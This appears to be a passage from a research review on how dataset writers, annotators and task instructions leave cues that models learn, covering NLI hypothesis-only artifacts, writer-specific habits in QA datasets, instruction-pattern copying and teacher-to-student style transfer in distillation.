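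Repairing a test can cause similar problems outside natural language inference. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited multiple-choice tests, including MMLU-Pro, a revision of a widely used knowledge test. The revision added answers that were written by a language model and meant to be wrong. They made the test harder, as intended, but some were implausible and others were correct.

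### Whether models use the cues when they have the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier has to use cues because it sees only the hypothesis, but a model that also receives the premise may have learned to do the task properly from the same data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the premise by hand so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. In one example, the hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a lush green field, and in the edited one she is riding it through the Sahara.

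A model that followed the cues in the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa, a language model that Srikanth and Rudinger had fine-tuned on SNLI with both sentences, gave the correct new label for about 73% of the 300 edited examples, compared with 16% for the word-counting model. They conclude that hypothesis-only scores are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the premise but don't prove it.

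RoBERTa's results are also consistent with some reliance on cues. It scored 91% on the ordinary test set but only 42% on examples edited from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain an added detail, and the model may have kept treating such details as a sign of neutrality even after the new premise confirmed them. The edited examples may also have been harder than ordinary ones.

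*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports a less reassuring result from a test that needs no hand-written examples. The researchers took examples that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one. The correct label is then almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Models trained on RTE, an older inference dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MultiNLI did so between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time, depending on the model, so they often kept a label that the premise no longer supported.

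Adding examples with random premises to the training data raised one MultiNLI model from 71.5% to 99.7% on this test without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The inattention therefore came from the training data rather than a limit of the model. However, a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would also pass, because randomly paired sentences rarely share any. Elazar and colleagues also had to leave out SNLI because two random captions about a man often still contradict each other.

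### Current language models

Large language models can do natural language inference from a written instruction, without fine-tuning on SNLI. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) gave two models samples of 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI hypotheses, with their premises. A RoBERTa model that others had fine-tuned for inference scored 98.9% on the easy ones and 83.1% on the hard ones. GPT-4o, which the researchers did not fine-tune, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. GPT-4o may have seen SNLI in its earlier training. If it had not, its 10.7-point gap suggests that the hard examples are largely just more difficult, a possibility the original split could not rule out.

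Another test replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses but only 28.1% of the hard ones, so it was clearly using the hypotheses' wording. GPT-4o, which was given images generated from that sentence, gave the original label for 45.5% of the easy hypotheses and 37.0% of the hard ones. The smaller difference suggests that GPT-4o relied less on the wording, though the switch to images makes the comparison loose.

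Newer models also rely slightly on familiar patterns. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.1 a balanced set of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs in which the two sentences were very similar in meaning. It answered "entailment" 40.7% of the time, although that was the right answer for only a third of the pairs. They then built examples with five cues that all favoured entailment, including a short hypothesis, many shared words and a hedge such as "might". GPT-5.1 scored 57.1% on these and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.4%, even when they reasoned before answering.

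Those two scores probably overstate the problem. The neutral examples, a third of the total, introduce someone with a unisex name and a typically male job, such as a constable called Alex, and then use "he" in the hypothesis. The intended label is neutral because Alex could be a woman. A model that takes "he" to mean Alex, as many readers would, gets all of these wrong and cannot score above 66.7%. Most of the five cues also depend on comparing the two sentences, so the results are weak evidence about cues in the hypothesis alone.

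Success without the full input is becoming harder to interpret as models get stronger. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. Some picked an option for a superficial reason, such as being the odd one out, but often the model guessed the question and answered that. When models that tried this got the right answer, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they got it wrong. A written trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these passed several standard checks. In their *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues therefore count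 a shortcut only if models find the answer without seeing the question and fail to reconstruct the question.

### The writer or the protocol

A hypothesis-only classifier receives sentences and labels with no record of the writers, so researchers can't tell from its score who produced the cues. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the cues mainly to shortcuts that workers take because of how the task is framed, but the habits of a small group of workers would also explain the words they found. Cues can also come from software, which produced the ungrammatical sentences in FN+, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports similar cues in hypotheses written by language models. Researchers need to know who wrote each example to separate the habits of particular people from the effects of the protocol.

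## Tests that track who wrote each example

Some datasets keep a code for the worker who wrote each example. Geva and colleagues obtained these codes for most of MultiNLI and for two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Each OpenBookQA worker received a scientific fact and wrote a question about it, along with the wrong answers. CommonsenseQA workers wrote questions that connect two concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.

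### How unevenly people share the writing

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Average per writer | Top writer's share | Top five writers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 1,059 | 9.6% | 22.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 65 | 24% | 52.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 84 | 17.1% | 69.8% |

The average contributor to CommonsenseQA wrote 84 questions, but the most productive one wrote about 1,900, and five people wrote 70% of the dataset. In OpenBookQA, one person wrote almost a quarter of the questions. MultiNLI's examples are more evenly spread among its writers, but the top writer still produced about 38,600 sentence pairs, seven times as many examples as OpenBookQA contains.

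Labelling can be as unevenly shared among annotators as writing. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined eight datasets in which people labelled existing text. In four of them, including one where people chose the funnier of two texts, a small group supplied most of the labels.

### Giving the model the writer's identity

Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with and without a code identifying the writer at the start of each example. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. A gain as large as the one on CommonsenseQA would appear by chance about one time in eight (p ≈ 0.12). Chance is a less likely explanation for the OpenBookQA gain (p = 0.018) and is practically ruled out for MultiNLI.

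A writer's code can help the model only if the link between text and answer differs from writer to writer. If all writers used "not" in the same share of their contradictions, knowing the writer would not make that word more useful to the model. The test therefore detects personal habits but not framing effects. These habits may go beyond style. For example, the code would also help the model if one worker had a looser idea of "neutral" than another.

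In ordinary use, a model has no such code and would have to recognise the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues tested whether it could by training BERT to sort examples into six groups, one for each of the five most productive writers and one for everybody else. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses naming that writer that are right. Guessing at random in proportion to each writer's output would give an F1 roughly equal to the writer's share, so between 0.11 and 0.17 for the top five in CommonsenseQA. The model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on them, and 0.8 on the top OpenBookQA writer. It scored below 0.5 on all five MultiNLI writers, perhaps partly because each wrote a smaller share of the data.

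These scores can reflect topic as well as style, because the writers worked from different facts, concepts and premises. A model could use the word "lava" to identify someone who wrote several questions about volcanoes.

### Testing on new writers

A model that relies on the habits of particular writers should do worse on examples by new writers. Geva and colleagues trained a model without any examples from certain writers, then tested it on those writers' examples. They did this separately for each of the five most productive writers and for five groups of five less productive writers. They compared each result with a random split of the same size, where the same writers could appear in both the training and test data. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with a minus sign where the model did worse on the new writers.

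| Dataset | Each of the five most productive writers | Five groups of less productive writers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −0.9, −13.5, −5.8, +8.2, +3.1 | −14.7, −19.4, −12.4, −13.7, −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | +4.2, +7.7, −2.8, −3.8, +1.6 | −9.5, +6.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 |
| MultiNLI | −2.5, −3.0, +2.9, +0.8, +4.6 | +2.5, −1.1, −4.6, −1.5, +0.5 |

The clearest drops are in OpenBookQA, where the model scored 12 to 23 points lower on each of the five groups of less productive writers. In the other datasets, it scored higher on some groups and lower on others.

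Some of these groups wrote very little. The one with the 23-point drop wrote about 44 questions, so each is worth more than two points, and its result had a standard deviation of 7.8 points over nine runs. More runs reduce the uncertainty only partly, because the new writers' 44 questions are the same each time. Still, chance is unlikely to explain five large drops out of five. The CommonsenseQA groups are about as small, and their standard deviations, between 7.0 and 10.8 points, are mostly larger than the differences, so they are weak evidence in either direction. The MultiNLI groups wrote 6,000 pairs or more, and their results varied by less than a point between runs.

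### Unfamiliar style or harder questions

A model may also do badly on a new writer because that person writes harder questions. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Geva and colleagues went back to the five most productive writers and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the withheld writer's examples into the training data, removing other examples at random to keep the training set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions should rise if the model was unfamiliar with the writer, but change little if the questions are simply hard.

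On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. These gains took few examples. For the fifth most productive OpenBookQA writer, who wrote about 360 questions, 30% is only about 110. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, even though 10% of the top writer's pairs is nearly 3,900.

The CommonsenseQA result also shows that comparing accuracy with a random split can be misleading. Before training on any of their examples, the model did better on questions by three of the five writers than on the random split, which suggests good generalisation. But training on a few of their examples raised accuracy much further, so these writers' questions must have been easy enough to hide the model's unfamiliarity with the writers.

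Geva and colleagues applied this check only to the productive writers, so harder questions could still partly explain the drops of up to 23 points on the small OpenBookQA groups. The model may also have learned something other than style from the moved examples, for instance if a writer asked several questions about the same fact.

In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested how models handle questions from new writers. They used TVQA, a set of five-choice questions about clips from television shows, but withheld the clips and subtitles, so a model had to guess from the wording or from general knowledge. RoBERTa still got 48.9% right on the full dataset, compared with 20% for random guessing.

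A further test used ten of the most productive writers. With all ten in both the training and test data, accuracy was 50.6%. When a model was trained on nine writers and tested on the one left out, accuracy fell for nine of the ten, by up to 20.6 points, and rose by 23.2 points for the other. On average, it fell by about 8 points.

They also trained separate models on 1,980 questions by one writer and tested them on other questions by the same person. Comparing the two experiments helps show whether a model does badly because a writer's questions are hard or because it wasn't trained on that writer's work.

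| Writer tested | Trained on the same writer | Trained on the nine others | Change from 50.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0 | 73.8 | +23.2 |
| w14 | 64.5 | 48.9 | −1.7 |
| w24 | 31.4 | 30.5 | −20.1 |
| w313 | 24.6 | 30.0 | −20.6 |

The 20-point falls for w24 and w313 reflect how hard their answers are to guess without the video rather than a failure to generalise, since a model trained on those writers' own questions did little or no better. The fall for w14 was only 1.7 points, but training on w14's own questions gave 15.6 points more than training on far more questions by other people. The model evidently learned something specific to w14 that it could not learn from the other nine writers' questions.

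### Why MultiNLI differs

Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI held up better because it is much larger and less dominated by a few writers. Without its most prolific writer, the training data still contain more than 360,000 pairs by other people, which probably include most ways of writing a contradiction.

This result also helps show who produced the cues, which hypothesis-only scores left open. If the model had depended on one writer's version of the cues, it should have improved after seeing some of that writer's examples. It barely did, so most of the useful cues are probably common to many writers, which suggests that they come from the task and its instructions. The gain of 1.6 points from adding the writers' codes suggests that personal habits also have a small effect. They matter much more in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

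### Four people explaining the same examples

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, avoided the problem of different topics by using data in which four annotators worked on the same examples. In the VariErr dataset, the annotators labelled 500 premise–hypothesis pairs and explained each label in a sentence or so, though a few explanations are missing. In a second dataset, R2, four annotators rated how closely the questions in each pair paraphrased each other, from −5 to 5, and explained their ratings.

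Explanations of the same example tend to mention the same things, which can drown out differences between the people writing them. Chen and colleagues reduced this shared content with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. Let u be the embedding of the input pair and v the embedding of an annotator's label and explanation, both scaled to length one. The product v · u measures how far v points in the same direction as u. They subtracted that part:

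r = v − (v · u) u

and scaled the result back to length one. In two dimensions, if u is (1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then v · u is 0.6 and r is (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1). Nothing in the direction of the input remains. Content can survive in other directions, so they checked how well a linear model could reconstruct the input's embedding. It recovered 18.0% of the variation from v and 4.5% from r in VariErr.

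Researchers trained a simple classifier on half of the examples to identify which annotator wrote each answer, then tested it on the other half. They also gave it averages of several answers by the same person. Because each answer is about something different, averaging cancels out much of the content but keeps the person's recurring habits.

| Answers averaged | VariErr accuracy (%) | R2 accuracy (%) |
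|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3 | 87.8 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 85.3 | 100 |
| 20 | 92.3 | 100 |
| 50 | 96.4 | 100 |

Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on VariErr was still 97.0% using v without the subtraction for averages of fifty, so at that size the averaging accounts for nearly all of it. The averages come from about 230 test answers per person and overlap heavily, so the 96.4% is less certain than it would be if every group used different answers.

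The embeddings include the label, so the classifier could also use annotators' labelling habits. In R2, one annotator gave low scores 59% of the time and another gave high scores 79% of the time, which may be why R2's annotators are so easy to identify. But people's wording differs too. A classifier that used only countable features of the explanations, such as length, negation and quotation marks, identified the VariErr annotators 50.2% of the time.

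To check that such differences come from the individual annotators, Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names among the explanations of each example 5,000 times. In VariErr, the real names accounted for 3.9% of the variation in the average feature, compared with 0.6% for the shuffled names. Each habit is only weakly linked to the annotator, but together the habits identify who wrote an explanation.

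### Fine-tuning on one person's answers

A model can also be trained to reproduce explanations, so this study is closer to chat demonstrations than the multiple-choice tests are. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to write labels and explanations. They trained a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each annotator on 250 to 300 of that person's answers. They also trained one shared adapter on everyone's answers, with the annotator's ID code in the prompt.

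They then averaged the models' answers in groups of twenty and used a classifier trained on the human answers to identify the annotator. The table shows the average probability the classifier assigned to the intended annotator.

| Training | Qwen3, VariErr | Llama, VariErr | Qwen3, R2 | Llama, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| Shared adapter with codes | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.800 | 0.305 |
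| Separate adapters | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.929 | 0.963 |

A few hundred answers by one person were enough for a model to pick up that person's recognisable habits, but the shared adapter hardly picked them up in three of the four cases. An ideal learner would use the codes to keep the four annotators separate. These models mostly seem to have learned a blend, much like what a model should learn from pooled demonstrations without codes.

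The habits are much harder to see in a single answer. Chen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compare a fine-tuned model's answer with the four human answers to the same example and pick the closest match. For the separate adapters on VariErr, DeepSeek picked the intended annotator 30% of the time with Qwen3 and 28% with Llama, compared with 25% by chance. Someone checking demonstrations one at a time could easily miss a habit that a model learns from hundreds of them.

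A model can copy an annotator's habits very recognisably and still do worse at the task. With Llama on VariErr, the separate adapters matched the intended annotator's label 51.2% of the time, while the shared adapter, which showed almost none of that person's recognisable habits, matched it 57.5% of the time. The shared adapter had about four times as much training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning the style came at the expense of learning the task.

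Training on comparisons can pass on these habits too. Chen and colleagues continued the training with pairs of answers to the same example, always treating the target annotator's answer as preferred and someone else's as rejected, though nobody had judged the preferred answers to be better. For VariErr, both answers in a pair had the same label. The probability of the intended annotator rose slightly, from 0.845 to 0.867 for Qwen3 and from 0.909 to 0.924 for Llama.

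### Different writers for training and testing

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write a dataset's training and test examples, and Yang and colleagues agree. This keeps styles learned from the training writers from inflating the test score, though it doesn't change what the model learns.

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up project, put the advice into practice. It introduced StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that, like the one in the title, require several unstated steps of reasoning. Twenty-three people wrote the 2,290 training questions, and six others wrote the 490 test questions. With only six test writers, one person who writes unusually easy or hard questions can noticeably shift the overall score, as w118 would have in TVQA. More test writers would help, and so would publishing accuracy on each writer's questions.

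Using different writers for the training and test sets does not protect a test from framing effects, since new workers who do the same task will probably leave many of the same cues. MultiNLI may be an example. A small drop in performance on new writers means only that the model doesn't depend much on particular people.

### Limits on each writer's share

Capping how much each person writes changes the training data itself. In the earlier example of three annotators and their bullet lists, having each write the same number of answers would reduce the proportion that open with a list from 60.5% to 40%, but any habit all three share would remain.

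StrategyQA's organisers limited the number of questions per writer and recruited new people throughout. They also trained models on the questions collected so far and rejected new ones that all the models answered correctly, so that repeating a formula no longer worked. The most common three-word phrase appears in about 1% of the final questions, compared with 9.2% in HotpotQA, an earlier dataset. But the organisers did not test the measures separately, so it is unclear how much the limit contributed. Even with the limit, the 29 writers produced an average of 96 questions each.

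Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked each of their writers for at most 32 reading comprehension questions, and 73 people wrote 1,225. Over seven pairs of experiments, accuracy averaged 87.5% both when the training and test writers were different people and when the researchers mixed everyone's questions at random. They describe their results as a replication of Geva and colleagues' finding that models do worse on new writers, but these equal averages don't show that. The result fits the idea that limiting the number of questions per writer keeps models from learning each writer's habits. The models may also have had little chance to learn those habits because they were trained on only 330 to 415 questions at a time.

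The choice of people who wrote the training questions made more difference. Malaviya and colleagues scored every writer on signs of low effort, such as working fast, copying from the passage, or always listing the correct answer first. These scores correlated with the writers' results on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Training on questions from the third of writers who copied most gave 83.8% accuracy on the remaining writers' questions, compared with 86.9% when the training writers were chosen at random. Six of the seven measures showed a similar drop. However, putting the low-effort writers in the training data left the more careful writers' questions for the test, and those were probably harder.

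### Training that uses annotators' identities

A developer could also keep all the data and have the model take account of who produced each item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for labels. Their method learns a weight w between 0 and 1 for each annotator while it fine-tunes the model. It treats the annotator's label as a mix of the model's own prediction and a random guess among K possible labels:

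P(label) = w · q(label) + (1 − w) / K

where q is the model's probability. Suppose there are two labels and the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.1. With w at 0.9 the formula gives that choice 0.14, so the training pushes hard to raise q. With w at 0.1 the formula gives 0.46, nearly the same as a coin toss, and the model can mostly ignore the label. The method needs no correct answers, because labels that fit the pattern in the rest of the data raise an annotator's weight.

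REALM raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment. Ghiasvand and colleagues had selected the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, so the gain would probably be smaller with a more typical group. On GoEmotions, where trained raters of similar quality labelled the emotions in Reddit comments, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.5%.

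Deng and colleagues keep annotators' differences instead of treating them as errors. Their model learns a list of numbers for each annotator and predicts the label that person would give. On a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, two such lists, one for the person and one for the person's past labels, raised BERT's accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6%. Adding the annotator's code to the text, as Geva and colleagues had done, lowered it from 47.1% to 39.2%. So when a model gains nothing from the code, the annotators may still have strong habits, and the model may just be unable to use the code. For annotators outside the training data, the learned lists lowered accuracy on the same dataset from 43.9% to 37.9%.

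Both methods work with a fixed set of labels, and Ghiasvand and colleagues list open-ended writing among the things REALM doesn't cover. Extending REALM to demonstrations would require changing its assumption that unreliable annotators guess at random, because a writer with a strong style is predictable. If one person wrote a quarter of the demonstrations in the same recognisable way, a model would soon predict that person's answers well, and a method that gives predictable annotators more weight could increase that writer's influence even further.

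## Experiments that change the instructions or replace the writer

Cues that many MultiNLI writers share probably come from the task and its instructions, but tests with worker codes show this only by elimination. Researchers can test this more directly by giving the same people different tasks or by giving the same task to a different kind of writer.

### The same people, different tasks

The stories that Schwartz and colleagues studied came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers wrote 49,255 complete five-sentence stories on subjects of their choice. For some of these stories, a worker other than the original writer later wrote two new endings, one right and one wrong. Both had to involve a character from the story and sound realistic on their own.

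The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted features, to tell the endings apart without the rest of the story. Its features were the length of each ending and its sequences of four characters and of one to five words. In the word sequences, the researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels so that the classifier would depend less on the topic.

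| Endings compared | Same writers? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong | Yes | 64.5 |
| Original and right | No | 68.5 |
| Original and wrong | No | 75.6 |

Guessing would give 50% in each case. Original endings averaged 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. Wrong endings more often began with a name and contained negative words such as "hates", while right endings had more adjectives and more uses of "and". Exclamation marks were a strong sign of an original ending.

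Because the same people wrote the right and wrong endings, the classifier's 64.5% accuracy is good evidence of a framing effect, but it doesn't quite prove that the effect is the same for everyone. One worker who wrote many endings might start every wrong one with a name, and Schwartz and colleagues report no test on new writers. The classifier may also have used some content, since a four-character sequence can capture most of a word like "hates". But the word sequences reached 61.2% on their own, so most of the difference seems to lie in sentence structure and common words.

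The comparisons with original endings are harder to interpret because both the writer and the task changed. Still, some features, such as starting with a name, indicated a wrong ending over a right one and a right ending over an original one. This would make sense if people's style shifts further as the task becomes less natural.

The organisers of the story test had asked one person to write both endings to each story, partly to keep individual style from revealing the answer. This did not prevent the framing effect. When choosing between a story's two endings, the classifier picked the right one 72.4% of the time without reading the story, only 2.3 points below the best system of the time.

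Better instructions might reduce the problem. Writers for COPA, another test of common sense, had to keep their alternatives brief and avoid names and slang, and the same method scored only 53.2% on it. But COPA has just 1,000 examples, which gives a classifier less to learn from, and its writers did not have to invent an incoherent ending.

### The worked example in the SNLI guidelines

Every SNLI worker saw the same three example sentences about two dogs in a field, and each example resembles a pattern in the finished dataset.

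| Label | Example in the guidelines | Pattern in the workers' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five most typical words, and vague amounts often replace exact numbers |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Writers often add a purpose |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | "Couch" points to contradiction 81% of the time |

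Gururangan and colleagues noticed the similarity for the entailment and neutral sentences. The figure for "couch" comes from a later count that covered about a quarter of the dataset.

The guidelines also explained that the couch sentence was false because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. This gave workers a general way to write contradictions, by naming an activity that rules out the one in the caption. "Sleeping", one of the strongest cues for contradiction, fits this pattern although it does not appear in the example.

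Other cues don't appear in the example. None of its three sentences contains a negation, yet "nobody" and "no" are strong signs of contradiction in SNLI. Workers probably thought of negation themselves because the task asked for something false. Even "couch" may come from the example less often than it seems, since "TV" is about as strong a cue and the guidelines never mention one. An indoor scene is an easy way to contradict a photo taken outside. Bowman and colleagues gave all the workers the same example, so SNLI has no sentences by people who hadn't seen it.

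### Patterns copied from instructions

Parmar and colleagues looked for the same effect in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. They read the examples in each set of instructions, about eight on average, and picked the most common pattern of two or more words. They then searched the finished datasets for that pattern and close variants.

| Dataset | Most common pattern | Instruction examples with it (%) | Test questions with it (%) |
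|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, on durations | "How long did" | 100 | 87.6 |
| HotpotQA | "Which is" or "In what is" | 87.5 | 54.2 |
| DROP | "How many yards" | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 36.4 | 60.0 |
| HybridQA | "Which is" | 29.4 | 15.1 |
| MultiRC | "What is" | 14.3 | 41.5 |

On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the collected data. In five datasets, including Quoref and MultiRC, it was more common in the training questions workers wrote than in the examples they had read.

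These figures show that the instructions and data resemble each other, but not that workers copied the instructions. "What is" is a common way to start a question in English, and the MultiRC result looks more like ordinary usage than imitation of one example in seven. Instruction writers and workers may also think of the same questions because they have the same task in mind. Parmar and colleagues reply that a duration question could just as well start with "For how much time", and that datasets with similar tasks have different dominant patterns, which match each dataset's own instructions.

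A small experiment gives stronger evidence. Ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions for MC-TACO and Quoref, with either the original examples or no examples.

| Questions for | Pattern | Without examples (%) | With examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, on durations | "How long" | 38 | 68 |
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 8 | 32 |

The participants also used more patterns when they saw no examples (10 instead of 4 for MC-TACO, and 9 instead of 5 for Quoref). More than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared without the examples, because that is how people ask about durations. For Quoref, the example seems to account for most of the pattern. The study is too small to measure precisely how much of each pattern comes from the examples, and graduate students may follow examples differently from paid workers, who have more reason to save time.

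### What copied patterns do to models

To measure the effect on models, Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned smaller and larger versions of two language models, T5 and BART, once on only the questions with the dominant pattern and once on all the questions. They then tested each model on questions with and without the pattern. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, averaged over the six datasets they used for both sizes.

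| Model | Trained on pattern questions: with pattern | Without | Trained on all questions: with pattern | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 52.6 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| BART-base | 46.6 | 33.6 | 46.9 | 42.0 |
| BART-large | 49.2 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 42.1 |

Models trained only on questions with the pattern scored 4 to 13 points lower on questions without it. Training on all the questions reduced the gap to between 1 and 5 points. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the questions without the pattern are harder.

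Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to such patterns. The T5 results support this, but BART had a gap of 4.9 points at both sizes after training on all the questions.

The largest effect was on DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers. A model trained only on questions like "How many yards" scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest, compared with 78.9 on the rest after training on all the questions. A model that has only seen "how many" questions may not have learned to answer with anything but a number. If so, the low score reflects a gap in what the data cover rather than a reliance on somebody's phrasing, which shows that copied instructions can narrow the task as well as the style.

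### Giving the SNLI instructions to language models

Another approach keeps the instructions but replaces the human writers with language models. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI guidelines to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote three hypotheses for each of a third of SNLI's training premises and all of its evaluation premises. They also tried PaLM 2 but excluded it because they agreed with only 77% of the labels in a sample of its output. For the other three models, they agreed with 84% to 94% of the labels, compared with 93% for SNLI's human-written hypotheses.

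They then trained BERT-based hypothesis-only classifiers on each writer's sentences and tested each one on all four sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on human text | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

When the training and test sentences came from the same language model, the classifier was right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for human text. A much simpler classifier that used only ten words scored above 60% on the models' sentences, but on the human ones it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

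The models used many of the workers' strategies. They used general words such as "person" and "activity" in entailments, added intentions or relationships to neutral sentences, and contradicted one activity with another. But each model also had its own recurring details. GPT-4 put "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. Mistral often wrote about people sitting on benches, and Llama 2 often added a celebrity.

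The models' higher scores are unsurprising, because SNLI mixes the habits of about 2,500 people, while each of the new datasets came from a single model, which generated more than 130,000 sentences. The researchers also set the temperature to 0.75, which favours each model's most common choices. The models did not receive the separate page of frequently asked questions that contained the guidelines' warning against reusing sentences.

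### The protocol or human habits

These results have two plausible explanations. The protocol may lead any writer to the same shortcuts, or the models may have learned human writing habits from their training data, which could have included SNLI.

The models appear to have copied from the prompt, which supports the view that the protocol is a source of the bias. "There", the first word of the entailment example, appeared 16,707 times in Mistral's sentences, 99% of them in entailments. "Couch" predicted contradiction in Mistral's text 91% of the time, and "catch" predicted a neutral sentence in Llama 2's 95% of the time. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, however, because the researchers reused the dog example to show the models how to format their output, so each prompt contained it twice.

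*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the longer version of the study, checks whether the models had memorised SNLI by comparing each generated hypothesis with the human one for the same premise and label. It divides the number of words the two sentences share by the total number of distinct words across both. For example, "There are people outdoors" and "There are two women outdoors" score 3 out of 6, or 0.5. The three models' averages were between 0.19 and 0.22, and a manual review of thousands of sentences found different content rather than paraphrases.

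This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a model could learn how people write such sentences without remembering any particular one. The researchers had hoped to include models with public training data so they could search it for SNLI directly, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

A classifier trained on human text scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%, top right of the table) than on new human ones, while a classifier trained on GPT-4's text scored only 65% on human text. GPT-4 seems to use some of the most common human cues more regularly than people do, and people use many others besides. GPT-4 could have arrived at those common cues by following the instructions or by imitating people.

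The differences between the models are easier to explain, because all three received the same instructions. The pool, the benches and the celebrities must therefore come from the writer. The task probably leads to the strategy, such as choosing an incompatible activity, and the writer supplies the example it uses most. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt. To separate the effects of the protocol from learned habits, researchers could give the models several versions of the guidelines, with different examples or none, and see which cues disappear.

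### Sentence patterns that pass from teacher to student

In the inference experiments, a language model's habits ended up in the inputs, but when developers fine-tune a chat model on a stronger model's answers, the stronger model's habits end up in the targets. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the *teacher* and the model that learns from them the *student*. If several teachers answer the same prompts and their students write differently, the difference must come from the teachers rather than the task.

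Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, ran this experiment with five teachers and GPT-2, a small older model, as the student, then tried to identify a student's teacher from its text. Comparing the student's wording with the teachers' barely helped. Sequences of four parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective, a noun and a verb, worked better. The students had picked up enough of their teachers' grammar that a classifier using the most common sequences identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

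Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They averaged how often each candidate teacher used such sequences over many answers, and ignored sequences that all the candidates used about equally often. They also corrected for candidates that write like most of the others, because these can look close to any student.

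Researchers trained two groups of 19 small models on answers from one of three teachers. One group learned mathematics and the other learned conversation. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for 18 of the mathematics models and 15 of the conversation models. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates, the method correctly identified none of those remaining as the teacher.

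The method depends on averaging over many answers, as in Chen and colleagues' study of four human annotators. Jang and colleagues used 200 prompts from each test set.

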